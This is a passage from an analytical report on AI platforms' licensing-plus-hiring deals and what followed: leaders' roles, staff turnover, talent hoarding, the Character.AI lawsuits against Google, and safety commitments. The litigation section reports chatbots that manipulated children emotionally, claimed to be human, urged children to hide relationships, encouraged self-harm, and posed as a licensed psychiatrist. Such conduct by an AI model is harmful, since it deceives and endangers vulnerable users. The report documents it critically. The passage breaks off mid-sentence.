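Deals that a platform abandoned for reasons unrelated to the developer's health would help with this, because the developer would resemble those that signed but would still have its team. Broughman and colleagues list several planned purchases of start-ups that collapsed under antitrust scrutiny. Adobe and the design-software company Figma abandoned their merger in December 2023, after 15 months. The security company Wiz rejected a $23 billion offer from Google in July 2024, reportedly because of antitrust concerns, and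 agreed to sell to Google for $32 billion the following March.

Wiz's price rose by 39% in eight months while it kept its staff, so the collapse of a deal need not harm a healthy company. But Wiz and Figma are poor comparisons for Adept or Inflection, because they had products that buyers wanted and did not need to pay for ever larger models. A developer that was running out of money when a platform withdrew would be a better comparison.

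Comparing these deals with full acquisitions would test whether a company would have done better under the platform's ownership, which is a separate question from whether losing its founders harmed it. According to OODA Loop, Google and Character.AI considered a purchase but decided that regulators were unlikely to allow it. Under Google's ownership, the chatbot might have had more money and computing power, or Google might have closed it. Character.AI's bankruptcy could therefore show that the company would have been better off as part of Google, even if it also shows that losing its founders did serious damage.

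## How much say the hired team has inside the platform

The founders who left their companies in these deals mostly took senior jobs at the platforms. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection ran Microsoft's consumer AI products, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took charge of Meta's AI research. Google made Noam Shazeer of Character.AI a co-leader of its Gemini models and put Varun Mohan of Windsurf to work on coding agents. David Luan of Adept led a new research lab at Amazon. By late 2026, Shazeer had left Google and Luan had left Amazon.

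A job title shows which projects someone runs, but less about who wins when executives disagree over staff, chips or the release of a model. Few such decisions are public, and no published figure shows how much money or computing power any of the five could commit without a superior's approval.

### Changing jobs at Microsoft and Meta

Suleyman first ran Copilot for consumers and reported to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In March 2026 Nadella put Jacob Andreou, who had run product and growth in Suleyman's division, in charge of Copilot and told Suleyman to focus on building models, according to The Indian Express's *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. Andreou also reports to Nadella.

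It is unclear whether the move was a promotion for Suleyman. The Copilot app had about 6 million daily users that February, against 440 million for ChatGPT, so Nadella had reason to want someone else in charge of it. But he said models would matter more than ever to Microsoft over the next decade, although he had earlier expected them to become commodities (The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*). Suleyman welcomed the move and said most of the future value would lie in the models.

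Microsoft had been preparing the change for about nine months, and its new contract with OpenAI made it possible, according to Exame's *Microsoft reposiciona liderança em IA com carta branca para desenvolver a 'superinteligência'* (2026). By joining Microsoft, the former Inflection team had therefore taken on a limit from Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI, which only Microsoft could negotiate away.

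Suleyman remains Microsoft's AI chief, but *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi was leading the company's Superintelligence team by August 2026. This may be ordinary delegation if Farhadi works under Suleyman. If he doesn't, Suleyman lost direct charge of a second major project within six months.

Wang's influence at Meta began before he worked there. In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, phoned him for advice, and two days later Wang sent a long memo recommending a small team of exceptional people and a willingness to start over. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, relays this account, which the two men gave on a podcast. Meta then rebuilt its AI group and recruited researchers from rivals. This is the clearest case of a hired leader shaping a platform's strategy, though it rests on what the two men chose to tell a friendly interviewer.

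They also recalled discussing a cheque of $100 billion or $200 billion in late 2025. Meta now expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice the previous year's. Zuckerberg asked Wang whether the plan would work, which suggests Wang had some real authority over a decision that was formally Zuckerberg's. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly warned Wang how bad failure would be for the company.

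Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left in November 2025 instead of reporting to Wang. In March 2026, Meta moved engineering teams and data pipelines from Wang to other executives, according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive*. Wang had wanted to focus on catching up with OpenAI and Google, while two long-serving executives, Andrew Bosworth and Chris Cox, wanted products that used Facebook and Instagram data. Wang reportedly complained to colleagues about Zuckerberg's "tight grip" on AI work.

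NDTV reported that Wang lost oversight of a model code-named Avocado, among other things. But according to Financial Express' *From Meta’s $14.3 billion bet to clash with Mark Zuckerberg*, he oversaw the model's creation and its launch as Muse Spark. Meta may have moved some of the engineers while leaving Wang responsible for the model, or the first reports may have exaggerated what he lost.

Wang's standing recovered in October 2026, when Meta released Muse Wonder, the first model from his lab that Meta considers frontier. Meta's shares rose, and the Financial Times named Wang as a possible successor to Zuckerberg, according to Exame's *Novo CEO da Meta?* (2026). Meta also kept Muse Spark closed, whereas it had previously published model weights. Accounts attribute that decision to the company, so it is weak evidence of Wang's power over releases.

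### Departures from Google and Amazon

Shazeer had one of the most important technical jobs at Google. He led Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. Reuters described him as a key figure in narrowing ChatGPT's lead (*Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to leave for rival ChatGPT’s OpenAI*, published in The Straits Times). In June 2026, less than two years after the Character.AI deal, he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. He works there on methods of building models (Chang, 2026, *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*).

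Dean and Vinyals left in August to start a company, so all three joint leaders had gone within about two months. Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini and the teams that make programming tools. The next main version of Gemini had already missed its planned June launch, but by the end of November Google was promoting coding agents that ran on Gemini 4. Google lost expertise, and perhaps time, when the leaders left, but it could still appoint a new leader and continue the work.

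Schneider (2026) notes in *How agents are reshaping software engineering* that Mohan is still at Google, where he leads Antigravity, its product for coding with AI agents. His job also includes building Windsurf's coding methods into Gemini, according to Financial Express' *Meet Varun Mohan, the Indian-origin AI founder*. Of the five, he has the job most like his old one. He probably works somewhere under Kavukcuoglu, who oversees both Gemini and the developer teams.

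At Amazon, Luan was vice president for agents and led a San Francisco lab that the company created in December 2024. The lab released Nova Act, a tool for building agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, and Luan wrote that the lab had scaled up training methods invented at Adept. In February 2026 he resigned to start something new, and Peter DeSantis, an Amazon executive of 27 years, took over. Mint's *Who is David Luan* reports that other Adept co-founders had already left.

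Five months later Amazon closed the lab and cut jobs in its AGI division (PCWPlus' *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon*). It said it would keep developing large models but focus on the work most valuable to customers. *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the resources went to a new project under a robotics specialist. Amazon owned the lab, so it could close it without asking anyone from Adept.

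The table compares each leader's formal post with what is known of his influence. A dash means that these accounts give no clear answer.

| Leader | Post after the deal | Reporting line | Documented influence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | Head of Microsoft AI, including consumer Copilot | Nadella | Leads model building; no longer runs Copilot | Microsoft's AI chief |
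| Wang | Head of Meta Superintelligence Labs | Works directly with Zuckerberg | Memo that preceded the rebuilding of Meta's AI group; advice on spending | Chief AI officer |
| Shazeer | Vice president and joint leader of Gemini | — | Credited with improving Gemini | At OpenAI |
| Luan | Vice president and head of the San Francisco lab | — | Brought Adept's training methods into Nova Act | Left in February |
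| Mohan | Leader of coding-agent work at Google DeepMind | Probably under Kavukcuoglu | Brought Windsurf's methods into Google's tools | Leads Antigravity |

### How long hired staff stay

Far less is known about the people who moved with these leaders. The closest evidence comes from two large studies of ordinary acquisitions. Each compares employees who joined a company when it bought their start-up with people the same company hired individually.

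*Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) uses US Census records on 3,700 high-tech start-ups bought between 1990 and 2011. The sample contains 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million ordinary hires who joined the same buyers in the same years. Kim matched the two groups on earnings, age and gender. In the first year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap narrowed over the next two years.

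Kim's explanation is that acquired workers did not choose their new employer. To test this, he measured how "entrepreneurial" each company was by the share of its departing employees who had joined young firms. Acquired workers were more likely to leave when their start-up scored higher than its buyer, by about 50% in the first year. The same mismatch had no significant effect on whether ordinary hires left; they had presumably considered it before accepting the job.

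The records do not distinguish resignations from dismissals. Kim therefore left out anyone who spent less than two quarters at the buyer and checked whether acquired workers who left were more likely than other leavers to become unemployed. He found no major difference, so dismissals probably do not explain most of the gap.

Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, reached a similar result from different data. They combined data on two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies with more than 30 million résumés. Stuart explains in Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?* that they paired each acquired employee with a "twin" who had a similar profile and joined the same company through ordinary hiring at about the same time.

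If Kim is right about choice, turnover after a licensing-plus-hiring deal should be closer to the 12% rate for ordinary hires. But the choice is constrained, because an Inflection engineer who turned Microsoft down would have stayed at a company that nearly everyone else was leaving. The true rate may therefore lie between Kim's two figures. If all 109 Poolside employees accepted Nvidia's offers, 13 to 37 of them would leave in the first year. This range is rough because Kim's sample ends in 2011 and covers many kinds of technology company.

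Kim also found that high earners left more often than their colleagues, probably because they had better offers elsewhere. The same should be true of AI researchers, whether they join through an acquisition or a licensing deal. The published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, adds that the difference in departure rates between acquired workers and ordinary hires was smaller when the founders stayed and when the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. Platforms often put the hired team to work on an existing product instead, such as Copilot or Gemini. The departures of Luan and Shazeer may also have made their former colleagues more willing to leave.

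None of these figures predicts what founders will do. Kim excluded founders from the main analysis because they usually help decide whether to sell, though including them did not change his results. Two of the five leaders here left within two years, but five people are too few for a meaningful rate.

### Hiring a team to keep it from a rival

A platform might also hire a team it has little use for. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) shows how this "talent hoarding" can be profitable. Its model has two rival companies and a start-up in an unrelated market, so neither rival buys the start-up to remove a competitor. Each rival may be a good or a poor match for the team, and only that company knows which. The first company to find the start-up can make an offer. If the founder refuses, the second company can make one.

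Suppose each rival earns 100 and the start-up earns 20 on its own, so the founder will sell for 20. A well-matched buyer's profit, before subtracting the price, rises to 150, and its rival's falls to 60. A poorly matched buyer's profit rises only to 110, and its rival's falls to 90.

The second company moves last, so it has nobody to forestall and buys only if it is a good match. The first company always buys if it is a good match. If it is a poor match, buying leaves it with 110 − 20 = 90, which is 10 less than it earns now. But if it does nothing and the second company turns out to be a good match, its profit will drop to 60, a loss of 40. It therefore buys when:

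*chance that the rival is a good match ≥ loss from buying ÷ loss if a well-matched rival buys*

Here the threshold is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. Above that, the first company hires a team that adds only 10 to its profit, although the team would earn 20 if left alone and could add 50 at the rival.

The result depends on one company finding the team first. If both companies know about the start-up and bid at the same time, the well-matched one wins in this example, because the two companies' combined profit is then 210 instead of 200. Hoarding also becomes less attractive if the founder can demand more. If she receives half the gain from a sale, the threshold rises from 25% to 40%. Hoarding can be more common with three competitors than with two, but it disappears when there are very many. A dominant company has a stronger reason to hoard because it has more to lose.

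Parts of this don't fit AI well. Every platform had heard of Character.AI and Scale, whose founders could bargain hard. But a few very large companies compete for these teams, and each could lose a great deal if a rival built a much better model.

Benkert and colleagues explain why hoarding people can be worse than hoarding technology. A company that buys software it cannot use well can sell or license it to a rival that can, but it cannot sell its employees. In their model, reselling the technology makes hoarding the team cheaper. This does not carry over directly to a non-exclusive licence, because the remaining company, not the platform, would usually collect the fee from a rival. Although the model describes purchases, Benkert and colleagues think that hiring a team directly, as Microsoft did with Inflection, can have similar effects.

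An article on Mondaq quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as raising this concern, saying that companies may "acquire talent not to utilize it productively but to preempt rivals from accessing it". Caminade and colleagues use the same words in their review to summarise the economic argument, so Meador was probably restating a theory. His remark should not count as evidence that the FTC has found hoarding.

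The careers of the five leaders suggest otherwise. Google probably would not have let Shazeer help lead Gemini if it had hired him mainly to keep him idle, and Wang, Suleyman and Mohan also received central work. Luan's lab had a product and customers, including the car-rental company Hertz, before Amazon closed it. The model predicts more hiring and, under some conditions, more layoffs when business worsens, but an ordinary change of priorities would explain Amazon's cuts equally well.

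This evidence covers only leaders. A platform could give a founder important work and still have little for the other engineers to do. It could also use a team productively after paying part of the price to keep it from a rival, and the team's later work would look the same whether or not the platform had that motive. The platforms' internal papers on why they made each offer and records of what the less senior staff worked on would be better evidence.

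### What the team gives up and what it keeps

A founder who runs an AI developer usually has voting shares, a board seat and the power to hold back a model unless the other directors object. Founders give these up when they join a platform. Platforms often pay them in shares, but these carry almost no voting power. For example, $100 million of stock in a $2 trillion company is a 0.005% stake. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so no stake Wang could realistically build would change a decision.

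Wang kept a seat on Scale's board when he left the company, according to Exame. Meta is a large minority shareholder in Scale, but Wang's board vote gives him some say over Scale's business and none over what Meta releases.

Losing the final say over a company's models matters less for a founder who could not have used it for much longer. Character.AI could not afford to keep training large models, but Shazeer had the chips to do so at Google. Founders in that position give up control of a small company's models and gain influence over much larger ones.

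That influence depends on superiors who can withdraw it. Nadella could take Copilot away from Suleyman, and Zuckerberg could move Wang's engineers, without any outside shareholder's approval. Nobody has reported that any of the five blocked a platform's release over safety. Disputes over releases may have stayed private, but a hired leader who objected to one would have to persuade an executive who could overrule him.

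The team can still resign, and the threat to do so is strongest when many people make it together, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. A team that has already changed employers as a group might do so again, although a platform can weaken the group by spreading it across several projects. One person's resignation has less force. When Shazeer left Google, OpenAI gained his knowledge, but Google kept every version of Gemini he had worked on and could release or change them without him.

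## Who answers for harm at Character.AI

Families who sued Character.AI over harm to their children also sued Google, and their cases are the best evidence so far on whether a platform is responsible for a developer's product. The first case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of talking to the company's chatbots. Google did not license Character.AI's technology or hire its founders until that August. The claims over his death therefore depended on what Google had done earlier, as the founders' employer and then as the company's cloud supplier, rather than on control it gained through the deal.

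### From Google to Character.AI

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised the early history alleged in the complaint by Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were Google engineers who worked on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021, she alleged, they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much into a model's words, because people assume that a person is behind the words they read. Google still encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology, but they left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI.

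Garcia's lawyers argued that Shazeer left Google to escape its safety checks, and quoted a podcast in which he described his new company's attitude as "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can". His lawyers replied that Google's policies had nothing to do with his decision and that he wanted to show how popular the technology could be in an entertainment app. Both sides' court papers accompany *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her statement to a US Senate subcommittee. The podcast is evidence that Shazeer valued speed, but not that he meant to avoid a particular safeguard. He did know about the risks, since he had co-written a paper on LaMDA that named safety as the first challenge.

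They also disagreed about how much of Character.AI's technology came from Google. Garcia alleged that engineers had invented and first built the underlying model at Google. Shazeer declared under oath that his company built a new model, which drew on research he had published while at Google but used none of Google's private code, data or trade secrets. He added that Character.AI got most of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023, and signed a contract with Google's cloud business that May after considering another supplier.

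Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023. If Shazeer's dates are right, the company had relied mainly on Google's competitors for the computing power to build the first chatbots Sewell used. Google was a supplier for most of the next ten months.

Google also received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, and gave it up as part of the August 2024 deal, apparently without ever converting it. This may partly explain why accounts conflict on whether Google invested in Character.AI.

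### Warnings before the deal

Google Play named Character.AI its first "Best with AI" app in November 2023, according to Futurism. TBPN Digest (2025) reports that weeks later, Google warned the company that it might remove the app over safety concerns. The digest adds that Character.AI would have lost about 80% of its users if it had changed the app to meet Google's requirements. The Information also reported a "stark warning on safety" before the deal, and said that employees worried about the chatbots' effect on children.

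The detail about Google Play comes from a second-hand digest, and no court examined it. If it is accurate, it matters a great deal because the 2021 concerns were about LaMDA, while this warning would show that Google knew of problems in Character.AI's own app around the time of Sewell's death and had a way to act on them.

In April 2024, Google DeepMind researchers published a paper on how chatbots can manipulate people. They warned that children and adolescents were easier to persuade than adults and that a chatbot could persuade a user to take their own life. For *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User*, Dupré asked Google whether its leaders knew of this research before the deal and whether the company had reviewed Character.AI's safety before investing. Google answered neither question. The paper appeared after Sewell's death, so it is better evidence of what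 Google could have known when it made the deal than of what it knew while he was using the app.

Google agreed to the $2.7 billion deal four months later. Shazeer declared that, around that time, Character.AI bought back all its outstanding shares, including his, and that he had no involvement with the company afterwards. In April 2025 the defendants told the court that Google was the only company with a licence to Character.AI's model, although the licence was non-exclusive.

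### Why the court let the claims against Google proceed

Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that another suit followed in Texas that December, and that Google stressed then that it was a separate company. In a statement to Dupré, Google called the two companies "completely separate, unrelated" and said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model or technologies. It also said it had not used them in its products. That claim is surprising given the multibillion-dollar licence, and it supports the view that Google mainly wanted the team.

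Being a separate company is not a complete defence, however. A brake manufacturer is usually separate from the carmaker it supplies, but it can still be liable if its brakes fail. Garcia made a similar argument about Google.

Google asked the court to dismiss her claims. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. On 21 May 2025 the court let most of the case proceed.

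Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for harm from a finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. The court said that Google would not be a component maker if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the model began at Google and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the product's design.

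In assessing Google's part in building the product, the court relied on the cloud contract. Garcia alleged that Character.AI could not have built or maintained its chatbots without Google's chips and infrastructure. The court contrasted this with an earlier case about a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, where joint design alone was not enough. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to believe in the characters.

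The court also had to decide whether an app can be a product, because product liability does not normally cover ideas or words. It treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages. It declined to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

In a declaration filed three months later, Shazeer contradicted the main allegations about Google's technology. He had an obvious interest in denying them, and the lawyers were still gathering evidence. The court never had to choose between the two accounts.

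### Knowledge, help and control

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI's wrongdoing. She had to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it carelessly failed to notice, and that it gave substantial help. The court thought the internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that Google knew. It also thought Google's cloud services could count as substantial help because Google had tailored them to Character.AI's needs. In an earlier case about terrorists' use of Twitter, the Supreme Court had found no such help because Twitter offered them the same service as everyone else.

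Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, criticises both parts of the decision. Google or Character.AI might have fixed the problems after 2021, in which case old warnings about LaMDA would not prove that Google knew of a defect in Character.AI. Goldman also fears that any company supplying a model could become liable for whatever others build with it, and might therefore stop letting others adapt its models. The court's emphasis on Google's close involvement reduces that danger but does not remove it, because the maker of a defective component can be liable even if it took no part in building the finished product.

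The ruling came closest to addressing control in its discussion of negligence. In Florida, a company that creates a foreseeable risk has a duty to reduce it, but only if the company is "in a position to control the risk". The court found that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing Character.AI and were in a position to control it. It did not explain how this applied to Google, which had not released the app, so the ruling only weakly supports the idea that Google controlled the product, even before the deal.

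The court was also unsure whether it had authority over the founders, who had no personal ties to Florida. Garcia argued that Character.AI was their "alter ego". To succeed, she had to show that they dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used its separate legal form improperly, and that this misuse caused the injury. The court gave her 90 days to look for evidence.

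Her lawyers then described the Google deal as the last step in a plan. They said Shazeer had built a risky product outside Google, protected Google's reputation while he tested it on the public, and sold the technology back. They called him the majority shareholder and sole director. Shazeer declared that he became a minority shareholder in March 2023 and that a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz joined the board soon afterwards. The two descriptions could both be true if they refer to different periods.

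He also declared that he did not consider returning to Google until about November 2023, and that he talked to Meta, OpenAI and xAI before choosing Google. If he did talk to them, a secret agreement from the start is less likely, since he would have had little need to look elsewhere.

In January 2026, about four months before the court's deadline for gathering evidence, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this case and others from families in several states. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. Companies often settle to avoid cost and publicity, so the agreement is not evidence that Google was responsible. Neither side had to prove its account, and no court decided whether Google had supplied a component or whether the chatbots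 caused Sewell's death.

### Safety measures after the founders left

After August 2024, Character.AI's own managers had the most direct power to make the chatbots safer. In December 2024 the company announced new protections for teenagers, which The Star's *Facing teen suicide suits, Character.AI rolls out safety measures* (2024) links to the lawsuits. Dominic Perella, then interim chief executive, explained them in Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). He wanted the service to be engaging and safe, and said that models made for entertainment should be "fun to talk to". These aims can conflict, because a more enjoyable chatbot may also be harder for a lonely teenager to leave.

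The company also introduced a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line, according to a news report that Senator Welch's office republished. The company later offered parents a weekly email about how long their child had spent on the site and which characters the child had talked to most.

These measures did not solve the problem. In September 2025 the campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025) published tests using accounts registered to children. Its researchers recorded 173 instances of chatbots manipulating users emotionally or encouraging addiction, including by claiming to be human. Some chatbots told the supposed children to hide romantic relationships from their parents. Such conversations were therefore still possible a year after the deal, though the tests do not show how often ordinary users had them. Common Sense Media's *Character.AI*,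 an independent rating, concluded that nobody under 18 should use the service despite its safeguards.

Character.AI took a much stronger step in October 2025, when it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It began with a two-hour limit and set the ban to start on 25 November (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It also introduced age checks. Lawyers for the families doubted how well the company would enforce the ban and worried that teenagers who were emotionally dependent on the chatbots would suddenly lose them.

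No one has reported that Google ordered or approved any of these measures. The known pressure came from lawsuits, an FTC inquiry into chatbots and children, and state officials. In December 2024, for example, the Texas Attorney General opened an investigation into Character.AI's treatment of minors.

After the deal, Character.AI also controlled the records of an earlier incident, so it decided what outsiders could learn about it, at least until a court ordered otherwise. Garcia told the Senate in September 2025 that she could not see her son's final messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

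Any management willing to lose its teenage users could bar them without the founders' expertise. Changing how a model responds to a distressed person is harder, and Character.AI had lost both founders and 30 other staff. It may therefore have kept real authority over who could use its product but lost some of its ability to improve how the product behaved.

Google could still put pressure on Character.AI by threatening to remove its app from Google Play, or by using the cloud contract if that was still in force. But it already had both options before August 2024. The known terms of the licence let Google use Character.AI's technology, but not decide how Character.AI runs its own chatbots. Google also lost a possible route to a shareholder's vote when it gave up its convertible note.

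### Later cases and the bankruptcy

In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Among other things, the state wants a court to stop Character.AI from misleading users and penalize it $2,000 per violation. The company told the Kentucky Lantern, whose report WKMS ran as *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), that it had gone much further than the law required by ending open-ended chats for minors. Mountain Top Media's *Kentucky sues AI chatbot maker* lists the company and its two founders as the defendants, but not Google.

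The Kentucky case may provide more evidence about the period after the deal than Garcia's could. In October 2026 the state released an uncensored complaint containing conversations it said took place in 2025, including some in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or extreme dieting. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that the circumstances of those chats are unclear. The complaint also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre about an abusive chatbot. If the email is genuine, the remaining company had direct notice of a problem it had the power to address.

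Pennsylvania also sued Character.AI in May 2026 to stop a chatbot from claiming to be a licensed doctor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). CBS News reports that the chatbot allegedly said it was a psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number.

A plaintiff suing Google over conversations in 2025 would have to rely on different facts from Garcia's. By the middle of that year, Character.AI relied mainly on other companies' open models, so the plaintiff would first have to find out which model had produced the harmful words. If it was one of Meta's, Garcia's theory against Google might apply to Meta instead.

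Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 made it more important to know who else might have to pay. According to Mint, the company hoped to use bankruptcy to settle its remaining disputes with states, foreign regulators and private plaintiffs together. But the cash from its two planned sales would not cover even the lowest estimate of its debts, so people with valid claims against the remaining company might recover little of what they were owed.

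The sale could also pass responsibility for the chatbots to a new owner. Forty state attorneys general filed a notice listing safety and privacy problems that any sale would have to address, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*. A hearing on the sales is set for 7 December, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. On 3 December, a court-appointed privacy monitor and the attorneys general opposing the sales asked to delay the hearing by a week, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026).

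### What a court would need to find

The table lists the four legal arguments from Garcia's case and how a licensing-plus-hiring deal might affect each. The tests come from the Florida ruling, and other states may apply different ones. The last column is an inference, since no court has ruled on a platform's liability for harm after such a deal.

| Argument | What the court must find | What the deal might add |
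|---|---|---|
| Component maker | The platform supplied a defective part, or its substantial role in building a part into the product made the product defective; the defect caused the harm | Usually nothing, because the developer supplies technology to the platform |
| Aiding and abetting | The platform actually knew of the remaining company's wrongdoing and gave substantial help | The hired team's knowledge of the risks; perhaps money that kept the product running |
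| Negligence | The platform created a foreseeable risk and was in a position to control it | Any contract term that lets the platform direct safeguards |
| Alter ego | A shareholder dominated the company and misused its separate legal form, which caused the harm | Little, unless the platform holds shares and runs the company |

The component argument fits these deals badly because a component maker supplies technology, whereas the platform receives it under the licence. Google received technology from Character.AI in August 2024. To become a component maker for a later version of the chatbots, it would also have had to supply Character.AI with something, such as a model, code or specially adapted computing services.

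Shazeer understood how Character.AI's models worked and what could go wrong with them before he became a senior Google employee. A court might therefore have to decide whether Google knew everything he had learned in his old job. Even if it did, Google would be liable for aiding and abetting only if it had also helped Character.AI commit the wrong.

The licence agreement would be the most useful evidence in a negligence claim. Garcia's lawyers filed a copy with the court, but their discussion of it is redacted in the public version of their argument. If the agreement let Google approve or block changes to the chatbots, Google would have had some control over the risk after August 2024. If it only let Google use the models, a family harmed in 2025 would need other evidence, such as messages in which Google told Character.AI which safeguards to use.

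## What happens to safety commitments and legal duties

A voluntary safety commitment binds the company that made it, and a legal safety duty usually falls on the company that trained a model or put it on the market. Neither moves with the staff, so after a licensing-plus-hiring deal, the remaining company may have to test, monitor and protect a model whose makers now work for the platform.

### Inflection's promises

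In July 2023, Inflection joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023), the company promised to have its safety team and outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses (red-teaming). It also promised to publish known limitations and to share findings about dangerous abilities with governments and other companies.

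That October, Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) explained how the company would do this. According to the policy, an in-house safety team reviewed each model before launch, and a model that failed could not be released. The team did not report to product managers, and it monitored for misuse around the clock. Inflection also planned to publish a technical safety paper, open its bug bounty program to the public by the end of the year, and release safety documents with every new model. Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive, reviewed training data with the company's lawyers.

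Five months later Suleyman and nearly all the staff left for Microsoft. No public document shows whether the safety team went with them, stayed behind or broke up. The CMA's examples of Inflection's staff before the deal include software engineers, product designers and recruiters, but not safety staff.

Two outside checks give some idea of what happened to the promises. In July 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had kept their commitments, and only Inflection did not reply. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what each had published by the end of 2024. Inflection met 11 and Microsoft 22. Four of Inflection's points were for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many companies earned those points only because their models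 produce neither. Inflection scored nothing for protecting its model weights.

Inflection beat Microsoft on one indicator, which covered whether safety teams had real power. Only Inflection and Google got credit for it, because they built safety reviews into launches and let the teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. Those reasons closely match Inflection's policy of October 2023, so Inflection may have earned the point for a team that had left nine months before the cut-off date. Wang and colleagues relied on published documents, which can stay online after the people they describe have gone. Inflection's low scores could also be too low, since it may have run tests without publishing them.

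It is also unclear what the July 2023 commitments still required of Inflection. They covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, many ordinary models released in 2026 would be covered. If it means the time of each release, the commitments would not cover new models from a company that no longer builds leading ones. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered the same issues. The White House set up no monitoring, so nobody had to settle these questions.

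Inflection made another safety commitment two months after the deal, when it had just lost most of the people who could have helped fulfil it. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists both Inflection and Microsoft among the companies that promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that studies how to evaluate AI models, lists Inflection among the companies that had signed but not published one. Twelve companies had published theirs by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

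### The policies that covered the team at Microsoft

The former Inflection team moved to Microsoft, which, like Inflection, had signed the White House commitments. Microsoft also signed the Seoul commitments and, unlike Inflection, later published a framework, the Frontier Governance Framework. Microsoft met two of the three indicators on protecting model weights, and no company met more.

Microsoft's commitments cover what the team builds at Microsoft. Nothing public extends them to Pi, and it is unclear how they apply to Inflection 2.5 if Microsoft sells access to it.

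Some other teams moved to companies that had promised more on safety than their old employers. Amazon, Google and Nvidia are among the White House signatories and on METR's list, but Adept, Character.AI and Poolside, which they hired from, are on neither.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the provider as the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, wherever the company is based. Using a model inside a product counts as putting it on the market, so a platform can't avoid the rules by offering its model only through a chatbot.

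The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. What the model can do matters more than the amount of computing, so the guidelines exclude a model that can only play chess, however much computing went into it.

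Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models that could seriously affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations, though a provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider must then:

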